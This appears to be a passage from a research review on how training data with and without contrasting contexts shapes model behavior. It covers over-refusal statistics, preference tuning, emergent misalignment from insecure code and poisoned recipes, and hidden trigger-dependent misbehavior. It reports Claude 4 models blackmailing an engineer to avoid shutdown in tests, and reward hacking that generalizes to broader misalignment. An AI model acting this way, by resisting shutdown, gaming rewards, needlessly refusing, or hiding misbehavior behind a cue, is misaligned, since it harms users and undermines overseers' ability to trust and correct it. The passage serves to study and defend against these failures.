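Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested more directly what sets off the refusals. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harmful intent and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving the documents legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything, refused 3.6% of these rewrites before training and 100% after training on refusals alone. When the researchers added harmless examples, weighted 0.8 in the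 loss against 0.2 for the refusals, the model still refused 71.4%. It refused 45.4% of looser rewrites that dropped several details of the original. The refusals therefore depended heavily on how closely a request resembled the training requests, even when the request was harmless.

### Harmless requests with alarming wording

The obvious remedy is to add harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. Developers have used these near-miss contexts for refusal for years. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls them borderline prompts. Meta tuned the ratio of borderline to adversarial prompts, used a higher share of borderline prompts in the more difficult risk areas, and included both kinds in supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The CoCoNot dataset (2024) pairs requests that a model should decline with a contrast set of similar requests that it should answer.

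Xue and colleagues compared 248 of their harmless rewrites with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The table shows the percentage of requests that the uncensored Llama 3 model refused.

| Test requests | Before training | Refusals and 22,000 general examples | Refusals and 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, everyday (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
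| Harmless, school math (GSM8K) | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless, alarming (OR-Bench-Hard) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful (SORRY-Bench) | 14.3 | 98.6 | 92.1 |
| Harmful (HEx-PHI) | 15.5 | 100 | 97.9 |

The matched examples did far better with about a ninetieth of the data, though the model refused slightly fewer harmful requests, by a few percentage points. The size of the advantage is doubtful because the refusal training on ordinary examples seems to have been unusually harsh. After 22,000 of them, the model refused nearly all school math, whereas Bianchi and colleagues' models kept answering general instructions after training on about as many. According to the paper's text, the matched examples also brought over-refusal below its original level, but in these results it stayed above that level.

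A more informative comparison in the paper varied how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful ones. Replacing the close rewrites with looser ones raised refusals of everyday requests from 21.1% to 54.6%, and the loosest rewrites raised them to 60.3%. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 8.0% to about 4%. So harmless examples prevent over-refusal best when they closely resemble harmful ones, but they also make the model somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests.

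*Safety for Whom?* (2026) drew the refusal boundary according to what the user wants. Its pairs keep the same event or institution but change the request from a factual explanation to persuasion or advocacy. Adding these pairs sharply reduced needless refusals near the boundary, while the refusal rate for target requests stayed high.

The developer also needs a source of helpful answers. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes them from the model itself, which is a form of replay. For each harmless prompt written to look like an attempt to get around the model's safeguards, the researchers sampled four answers and kept one that wasn't a refusal. Their 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and they could keep 91% of the prompts. If refusals were spread evenly across prompts, all four answers would be refusals for only about 0.1% of prompts, not 9%. The model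 must have refused some prompts nearly every time. The method discards those prompts, which need contrast most, so a developer would have to get answers to them from a person or another model.

### Answers that are cautious in both contexts

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated 16,000 harmless requests with alarming wording. They used one language model to make the requests sound more alarming and another to judge whether they were still harmless, and kept only requests that at least one of several models refused. Each training answer distinguishes a safe reading of the request from an unsafe one, responds to the safe reading in detail, and warns about the unsafe one.

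The researchers added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones and fine-tuned base models on the mix. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Higher percentages are better in every column.

| Training data | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: SORRY-Bench | Harmless: OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless: FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 100 | 94.7 | 44.6 | 57.4 |
| The same with FalseReject | 100 | 95.6 | 64.7 | 98.8 |
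| General reasoning examples | 17.1 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 97.3 |
| The same with FalseReject | 100 | 97.8 | 100 | 100 |

The model trained on general instructions already handled harmful requests well, and the additions mainly reduced its needless refusals. The improvement was much larger on FalseReject's own test set than on OR-Bench-Hard, so part of it may be specific to how the researchers generated requests.

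The reasoning model had the opposite fault, and the same kind of data corrected it even though the added requests were all harmless. This probably worked because the answers themselves demonstrated caution. But the measure may overstate the result. It counts a cautious partial answer as a success on both harmful and harmless requests, along with refusals of harmful requests and full compliance with harmless ones. A model that gave a cautious partial answer to every alarming request would therefore score 100% in all four columns without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Testing whether the model learned the condition would require comparing how often it gives each kind of answer to harmful and harmless requests.

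OpenAI has moved away from a sharp boundary between refusing and complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and otherwise rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as a safer alternative. In the company's comparisons, GPT-5, which was trained this way, was safer than the earlier o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and considerably more helpful. The behavior still depends on context, but a model that misjudges a borderline request can make a smaller mistake than a full refusal or full compliance.

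Over-refusal rates for current products can include blocks by separate classifiers, and they depend on how refusals are counted. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models have nearly solved the older test sets. On OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of requests, and a separate classifier blocked another 17.4%. Fine-tuning the model on contrast data could reduce only the 6.2%. Across all the study's test requests, searching for refusal phrases, as Xue and colleagues did, gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while judges found 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. A low rate on a fixed test set also doesn't rule out pockets of needless refusal like those that SURF found in several frontier models.

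### What preference pairs leave open

Preference data may seem to solve the problem, because every example includes a response that the model should avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. For a context c, a request x, a preferred response A and a rejected response B, let

m(c) = β[log (π(A | c, x)/π_ref(A | c, x)) − log (π(B | c, x)/π_ref(B | c, x))],

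where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β is a constant. The loss is

L = −E[log σ(m(c))].

At the start the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. As training makes A more likely relative to B, m rises and the loss falls.

Let A be a playful answer about tides and B a plain one. In the simplest dataset, every pair has the playful persona as its context and A as the preferred answer. The developer can also add a swapped pair for each original, with no persona and B as the preferred answer. The table shows the average loss on each dataset after four possible changes to the model.

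| Change in the model | m with persona | m without | Loss, persona pairs only | Loss, swapped pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| More playful everywhere | 4 | 4 | 0.02 | 2.02 |
| More playful with the persona only | 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| More playful with it, plainer without it | 4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With persona pairs only, the last three changes are equally good, so the model can't learn from the rejected responses when to be playful. With the swapped pairs, a model that changes by the same amount in both contexts can't get its loss below 0.69, the value before training, so it has to use the context to improve.

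As a side effect, the swapped pairs also reward the model for being plainer without the persona than it was at the start of training, because m measures change from that point. A developer who only wants to preserve the default behavior might prefer replay or a KL penalty.

### Experiments with reversed preferences

Gallego (2024) ran almost exactly this comparison in *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*. One system prompt described a harmless assistant and the other an uncensored one. Each harmful request had an uncensored answer and a safe revision. Ordinary DPO used only the harmless prompt, with the revision marked as preferred. Configurable safety tuning added the same pair under the uncensored prompt, with the preference reversed. The table shows the share of answers that matched the system prompt.

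| Model and training | Harmless prompt | Uncensored prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, original | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| With ordinary DPO | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| With swapped pairs added | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SOLAR-Instruct-10.7B, original | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| With ordinary DPO | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| With swapped pairs added | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Ordinary DPO made the models refuse even under a prompt that asked for the opposite, although its training never used that prompt. The swapped pairs removed this severe leakage without new answers. But Gallego tested only the two prompts used in training with swapped pairs, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would do under a third. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025) extends the method to system prompts that ask for different degrees of a quality, such as formality, and again swaps the preferred and rejected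 answers when the prompt changes.

In ordinary preference data, a response often loses because it missed one requirement of the prompt. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where such a response would have been right under another prompt. For example, a response with three good bullet points fails a prompt that asks for two but satisfies one that asks for three. The researchers collected 1,443 ordinary pairs from Qwen3-4B's near misses. For 282 of them, a stronger model wrote a new prompt that the failed answer satisfied, which gave a reversed pair where that answer was preferred.

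They then checked the sign of m, averaged per token, on 146 held-out cases. The table shows how often training had moved the model toward the right response.

| Added to the ordinary pairs | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| 282 duplicates of ordinary pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| 282 reversed pairs, requirements altered mechanically | 95.9% | 32.9% |
| 282 reversed pairs, prompts written to fit | 100% | 62.3% |

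If training under the original prompts had no systematic effect under the new ones, the last column would be near 50%. A value of 6.8% means the model learned to avoid the rejected answers almost regardless of the prompt. It doesn't mean the model would choose the wrong answer 93% of the time, since m measures only the change. The duplicates rule out the number of pairs as the explanation. Even with the best reversed pairs, the average m under the new prompts ended close to zero, so those pairs mainly canceled the leakage.

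The fit between prompt and answer mattered. In a blind check of 200 held-out cases, human raters agreed with the reversed preference 99% of the time, so the labels were sound. But when the number of reversed pairs rose from about 20% to 30% of the number of ordinary pairs, the average score on one instruction-following test fell from 35.5 to 32.8, below the 34.4 scored by the model trained without reversed pairs.

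Leakage was also much weaker in a second domain, where the model had to call software functions with the right arguments. After training on ordinary pairs alone, the model had the right preference under the new request 75.9% of the time, and adding reversed pairs raised this to 82.4%. Perhaps a request to book a table for four makes the argument "4" so likely that the model needs little training to connect them.

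Real deployments need more than two contexts. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow a safety policy written in the system prompt. A game studio's policy, for example, might allow violent scenes but not severed limbs. The researchers matched each training request with policies that allowed it and policies that didn't, and produced 122,000 preference pairs. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with policies like those in training and with policies about kinds of risk that were not in training.

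| Training | Helpful and allowed, familiar | Helpful but forbidden, familiar | Helpful and allowed, new | Helpful but forbidden, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, policy in the prompt | 23.7% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.5% | 17.2% | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning already included context contrast, because the right answer depended on the policy. It made the model much more helpful but also much more likely to give forbidden help. The rejected answers in the DPO stage reversed most of the increase in forbidden help. Response contrast therefore seems most useful when the pairs also cover both sides of the condition. The final model still gave forbidden help more often than the original, and the rate nearly tripled on policies about new risks.

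### Reward models that neglect the context

In reinforcement learning, a reward model may have to judge whether an answer suits its context. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents more than 20,000 examples that test this ability. In one, a user wants an essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer emphasizes nutrition and history, the other economics. The first is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the second for a student entering a business competition. Each example is paired with another in which the context reverses the preference, so a reward model that ignores the context does no better than chance.

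Pitis and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which picked the preferred answer 51% of the time without the context. When a sentence stated what the answer should emphasize, accuracy was 86.7%, and training on preferences that reverse with the context raised it to 98.5%. When the context only described the user's situation, the same training raised accuracy from 74.9% to 96.2%. The gain was smaller on a separate dataset not used in training, from 67.9% to 78.7%.

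They also told reward models to give bad answers higher scores. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, the original model still agreed with people's ordinary preferences 64.8% of the time. After training on reversals, it agreed 51.8% of the time, but a model that followed the instruction would have agreed well under 50% of the time. A reward model's general standard for good answers can thus outweigh an explicit context. If such a model supplies the reward, the policy may not learn to depend on context even when the training set contains many different contexts.

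### What models learn from wrong answers

Response contrast has benefits of its own. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured them by training two copies of a model separately, one on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and the other on wrong ones. They scored each answer a to a question q by

log p_right(a | q) − log p_wrong(a | q),

and chose the answer with the highest score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B began at 60.0% accuracy. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 66.3%, and using both copies raised it to 81.2%. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best continuation of a text, the figures were 83.2%, 84.7% and 96.3%.

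Most of the gain on the science questions appeared abruptly between 64 and 256 wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than 1 point on average. Replacing the copy trained on correct answers with the original model gave a similar result, so the improvement came mainly from the wrong answers.

Plausible wrong answers helped most. If the question is which substance is a compound, "salt water" helps more than an answer to a different science question, and that helps more than "is playing the piano". Even such unrelated text raised accuracy to about 70%. A few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge. The copy trained on wrong answers may learn what makes an answer sound plausible, so that subtracting its score leaves more of what makes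 an answer correct.

The method only ranks given answers and can't easily write new ones, so the size of the gain may not carry over to chat models. It also contrasts right and wrong answers to the same question, and the researchers did not vary the context in which an answer is right. In practice, a competent plain answer is probably a better rejected response than gibberish for teaching playfulness under a persona.

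*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the preferred responses matter more, because their quality limits what DPO can achieve, while making the rejected response worse adds little once the two differ enough. This is compatible with Hamdan and Yuret's finding, since neither supports using absurd rejected responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) warns that DPO can make both responses less likely and shift probability to answers that appear nowhere in the preference data. Similarly, with Wang and colleagues' ordinary pairs, even the preferred answers were less likely by step 100 than before training. A developer should therefore read what the model writes in each context and not rely on the loss.

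### The goblin case

The goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models show what can happen when a reward compares responses only within one context. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. It found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common and OpenAI traced them to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. The system prompt for that personality asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor and never mentioned goblins.

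The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it. To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

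Although that reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For rare behaviors, equal proportional increases mean nearly equal increases in the logit. In the two-weight model from the discussion of single-context training, this happens only if the context input *a* is close to zero, so that almost all of the change falls on the shared weight. The 78-fold difference would then come mostly from the Nerdy prompt itself, which already made whimsical language more likely, rather than from a condition the model learned in training. This would explain how a behavior can be highly concentrated in one context even though training increased it everywhere, but it is an inference, and OpenAI did not publish the rates needed to check it.

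Rewarded answers contained the tic, so it became more frequent in the answers that the model generated during training. Some model-generated answers were then used for supervised fine-tuning, which probably made the tic more frequent still. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, where raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused. The company doesn't report whether the reused answers kept the Nerdy prompt. If they didn't, they were direct examples of mentioning goblins in ordinary conversations.

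OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. It also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when the comparison excluded the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality to users, so retiring the prompt hadn't removed the behavior. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

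In its account, OpenAI mentions no training signal that discouraged creature metaphors outside the Nerdy condition. If there was none, training lacked a comparison under the default prompt between answers with and without these metaphors, with the plain answer scoring higher. A KL penalty under the default prompt might also have helped, though in Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment such a penalty prevented the behavior under the training prompt as well. Filtering out the words is simpler and suits a company that doesn't want the tic anywhere. Keeping the metaphors for Nerdy users would require the comparison, and the company would also have to keep the Nerdy prompt attached to any answers it reused.

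## When benign data confines bad behavior instead of removing it

A developer who suspects that a training set contains harmful examples, but can't find them all, may dilute them with good ones. If the good examples come from different contexts from the harmful ones, the two sets together provide the same contrast that a developer would use to teach a conditional behavior on purpose. The model may then learn to misbehave only in contexts like those of the harmful examples, instead of learning not to misbehave at all.

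The poisonous recipes that Dubiński and colleagues created show how this can happen. One of their datasets contained these 6,000 recipes:

| | Fish or seafood | Other dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous recipe | 1,200 | none |
| Safe recipe | none | 4,800 |

The safe recipes contradict the rule "always poison the food", but not the rule "poison the food if it contains fish". Only safe fish recipes would contradict both, and the dataset has none.

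### Emergent misalignment and the insecure-code dataset

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful data often makes it behave badly in unrelated situations too. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 and described it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the vulnerabilities. Afterward the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests didn't behave this way.

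Most later studies use Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rate of misaligned answers is sensitive to the choice of judge and thresholds, so rates are hard to compare between studies. Models with the same rate on the eight questions can also misbehave in quite different ways.

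The original experiments had already shown a sign that context mattered. Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when Betley and colleagues changed the questions to resemble coding tasks.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same broad effect after training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They also found that training on benign data seemed to remedy the misalignment, even when the data had nothing to do with alignment. In a model trained on insecure code, 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely. But their test consisted of 44 prompts on subjects such as health, money and political opinions, so it could easily miss misalignment that appears only in coding contexts.

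### Mixing good data with bad

Dubiński and colleagues looked for such hidden misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipe datasets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked the models the eight questions in ordinary and sea-themed versions, and collected 100 answers to each. The table shows the three pairs they highlight for GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes.

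| Subject of the question | Ordinary version | Sea-themed version |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Being bored on a road trip (a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party (a seafood dinner party) | 0% | 1.4% |

The dinner party difference could be chance, but the fishing trip difference probably isn't. The questions don't ask for recipes, so the model had associated broader misbehavior with the sea, not just poisoning with fish.

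Misalignment was less confined to sea-themed questions in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions in any of the mixes, but its appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some even with 10% poisonous recipes. As the share of poisonous recipes rose, misaligned answers became more common on both sea-themed and ordinary questions.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with benign data that looked nothing like it, which consisted of ordinary chat requests and answers from GPT-4.1. They asked the eight questions first with no system prompt, then with a system prompt instructing the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The system prompt contained no harmful request, and GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under it before fine-tuning.

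| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, no prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Replacing just a tenth of the insecure code with chat made GPT-4o look almost harmless without the coding prompt. With the prompt, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate by less than 3 percentage points, and some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. Souly and colleagues similarly found that large amounts of ordinary data hardly weaken a planted trigger.

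The averages also hide differences between individual questions. When a question offered to grant GPT-4o a single wish under the coding prompt, misaligned answers at some point became rarer as the share of insecure code increased. On other questions, misalignment appeared suddenly above a certain share. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest rates did not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A developer who halves the amount of bad data therefore can't assume that the model is safer on every question.

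Misalignment rose not only with the coding prompt but also when the researchers put a question inside a web application template, presented it as a variable to fill in, or added a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, though the note had a weaker effect than the templates. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner", which many real users might write.

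Not every model reproduces the result. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Dubiński and colleagues' mixes of code and chat, and at most 2.4% of its answers were misaligned under the coding prompt. But insecure code alone had also had little effect on this model, so the chat data had little misalignment to hide. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment from insecure code in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. In the runs where misalignment emerged, the models had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. Stopping training early could therefore avoid much of the problem, if the developer also tests the earlier versions of the model with coding cues.

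### Does it matter whether the good data resembles the bad?

The rates in the recipe and code experiments aren't directly comparable, because the harmful behavior and the cues were different. The datasets also differ in how many features the model could learn as cues. Good and bad examples in the recipe data share a format and a subject, so the main ingredient is the only intended difference, while the bad examples in the code mix differ from the chat in subject, format and kind of request. A developer therefore has more possible cues to test with the code mix.

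Adding good data that resembles the bad data may not confine bad behavior to a narrower condition. In Mai and Kaczér's experiment with poisonous recipes, four fifths of the recipes used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B were safe. The model still gave misaligned answers to 5.4% of ordinary questions, 17.8% of questions with a marine cue, and 25.3% of questions preceded by a sentence about cooking. It had not reliably learned to treat cooking as harmless and fish as the exception, so a developer who mixes safe recipes with dangerous ones still needs to test the model on cooking in general.

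### Adding good data afterward

Benign data can also come after the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the rate of misaligned answers was close to zero without the coding prompt and 0.41% with it.

They stress that a model can pass the ordinary test and still be misaligned under the coding prompt. That is true, but 0.41% is very low, roughly ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs). Mixing left a rate of 22.3%, even when insecure code made up only 20% of the data. In the sequential experiment, the 6,000 insecure examples made up 37.5% of the total, so mixing did worse despite having a larger share of benign data.

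The order of training is a more likely explanation. When benign and insecure examples are mixed, the insecure ones keep reinforcing the bad behavior in its own context. When the benign data comes last, nothing reinforces the behavior, and the model may gradually lose it even in contexts that the benign data doesn't cover. Souly and colleagues likewise found that a long final stage of harmless data nearly erased a trigger that survived when the data was shuffled. A developer who wants to remove a behavior should therefore prefer putting benign data last to mixing it in, though this still may not remove everything. DeepSeek-V3.1 remained misaligned under the coding prompt after about 43,000 benign conversations, and the other coding cues still brought out more misalignment than ordinary questions did.

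### Safety training that covers only chat

The same problem can occur when the good data is a company's own safety training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to hack rewards and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agentic tests, such as realistic work in a coding tool. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment.

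Anthropic's released models had a similar gap. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this behavior to pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI, rather than to bad fine-tuning data. They think it persisted mainly because nearly all the safety training at the time consisted of chats without tools. That training therefore left the behavior in place in settings the chats didn't cover. A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, adds that a scaled-down version of this training on a smaller model reduced such behavior only slightly and stopped helping early on.

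Kutasov and colleagues widened the context by adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the chat tasks they used for reinforcement learning. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering them. The change produced a small but significant improvement on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Evidently, the good examples helped more once they shared even superficial features with agentic tasks.

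However, their best dataset did not resemble the tests. It consisted of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. It improved the test results as much as a dataset 28 times its size that imitated the test scenarios. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misalignment rate was 19 times as high. So good data doesn't always have to come from the context where the bad behavior occurs. It may generalize further when the answers explain why an action is right, though this evidence comes from one company's models and a few kinds of scenario.

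### Is dilution still worthwhile?

Dubiński and colleagues accept that dilution still makes models safer overall, and Mai and Kaczér's main experiment lets us check this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, plus 20% as many good examples. They then asked the eight questions with and without a cue, a sentence about the user's situation. For example, the user mentions changing the company's admin passwords and then asks how to make a quick buck. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, first without a cue and then with one.

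| Good examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 / 63.4 | 37.7 / 69.5 | 34.4 / 75.3 |
| General requests | 1.9 / 18.9 | 2.9 / 41.9 | 5.6 / 58.2 |
| Half general, half with added context | 1.2 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 6.1 | 6.0 / 12.8 |

General requests lowered the rate in every column, with and without the cue, so adding them was clearly better than doing nothing. (The reductions with the cue are somewhat uncertain, because about 40% of the untreated models' answers to those prompts were incoherent and didn't count.)

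How much this helps users depends on how often the cue occurs. If a fraction q of conversations contain it, the overall rate of misaligned answers is

(1 − q)·u + q·c,

where u is the rate without the cue and c the rate with it. Suppose a tenth of the conversations mention a medical situation. General requests then lower the overall rate from 38.5% to 10.9%, a large improvement, although a test without cues would suggest 5.6%. But a company that fine-tunes a model on medical advice probably wants to use it in a medical app, where nearly every conversation contains the cue. There the rate would be close to 58%. The ordinary test is therefore most misleading for the product that the training data was meant for.

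Dilution can also do harm indirectly. A developer would notice a model that gives misaligned answers a third of the time and would probably not release it. A rate of 2% or 5% is easier to miss or dismiss, so a partial improvement can lead the developer to release a model they would otherwise have kept working on.

### Good answers in the context of the bad ones

The last row of the table shows Mai and Kaczér's method, ContextLift. They see the problem as a shortcut. In the mixed data, a sentence about a security problem never appears with a good answer, so the model can use the sentence as a cue for a bad answer.

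ContextLift fills the missing cell with a simple program. The program takes the opening sentences of randomly chosen training prompts, stopping before the first request, and adds them before or after the requests in copies of general good examples, leaving the answers unchanged. In one example, a user who feels overwhelmed by security alerts asks for the Instagram account of Elsa from *Frozen*, and the model learns the same harmless answer as before. The copies replace half of the general examples, so the total amount of training doesn't change. The developer doesn't have to know which training examples are bad, or whether any are.

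To find out what made the difference, Mai and Kaczér varied the copied examples.

| What the copies contained | Security, with cue | Legal, with cue | Medical, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| A sentence from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| A sentence from the fine-tuning data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Repeating good examples did not help. Adding an everyday sentence about the user's situation, unrelated to the bad data, provided roughly three quarters of the benefit. The model may have partly learned to misbehave whenever a user described a situation before asking something, because the general examples rarely had that form. Covering the form of the bad examples may therefore matter more than covering their subject.

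ContextLift confines the bad behavior without removing it. When users directly asked for advice on the trained subject, the models still gave misaligned answers 93% to 99% of the time. The models learned a more exact condition for the behavior, which is useful to someone who wants it in that narrow context but isn't enough for a developer who also needs good answers to medical questions. Many of the remaining failures under the cue also came from this retained behavior. The model ignored the question and gave bad advice about the situation the user had mentioned.

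Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, provide separate evidence that good data should cover the affected subject. They trained four small models on 1,000 appropriate examples, such as advice to researchers to keep or share their data, so there were no harmful examples to filter out. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data, and their rate of misaligned answers on such questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce this rate, but adding good examples about privacy did. On the standard eight questions, these models gave misaligned answers at most 0.8% of the time.

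If a developer knows which data is suspect, the good examples should cover the same subjects, formats and kinds of request, with correct answers. If the developer doesn't know, adding sentences from the training prompts to general examples is an easy precaution. The prompts used for replay and KL penalties should be chosen the same way, because holding a model to its old behavior on ordinary chat doesn't cover coding contexts.

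### Choosing which cues to test

The training data is the best guide to which cues to test. For the insecure code, obvious candidates are templates, requests for Python strings and users who mention programming. For bad medical advice, they include descriptions of symptoms followed by an unrelated question. If the model will use tools, the developer should also test it in agentic tasks, even when all the suspect data is chat. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompts and educational framings can become cues too.

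When there are too many candidate prompts to test, a measurement on the original model can help rank them. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states that harmful training prompts produced before fine-tuning, then measured the cosine distance from this average to each of 822 test prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data brought out more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The relation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best correlation. Distance is still a reasonable way to decide which prompts to test first.

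Li and colleagues consider this evidence against the idea that harmful data simply gives the model an evil persona. When they used a system prompt to make a model evil, the harmfulness of its answers didn't depend on distance from any training data. However, Wang and colleagues found an internal feature associated with toxic characters that was active in all their misaligned models, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. Both findings can hold if the feature helps produce the bad answers and similarity to the training data affects how strongly it activates. The distinction matters little for testing, because a persona that appears only near the training data is as easy to miss as bad behavior that appears only there without a persona.

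The format of the bad data also affects how much an ordinary test can detect. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice datasets as code, and harmful code datasets as advice, while keeping their content. Misalignment on the standard questions fell by about half on average. A clean result on conversational questions is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the suspect data is code than when it is advice.

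## Inoculation prompts and what a fixed training prompt does

A developer can leave flawed data as it is, rather than adding good examples, and put an inoculation prompt above every example. The developer uses this prompt to request the unwanted trait during training, then removes the prompt afterward. Models trained this way often show the trait much less than models trained on the same data without the prompt. Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method in October 2025, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues.

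### Learning one of two traits

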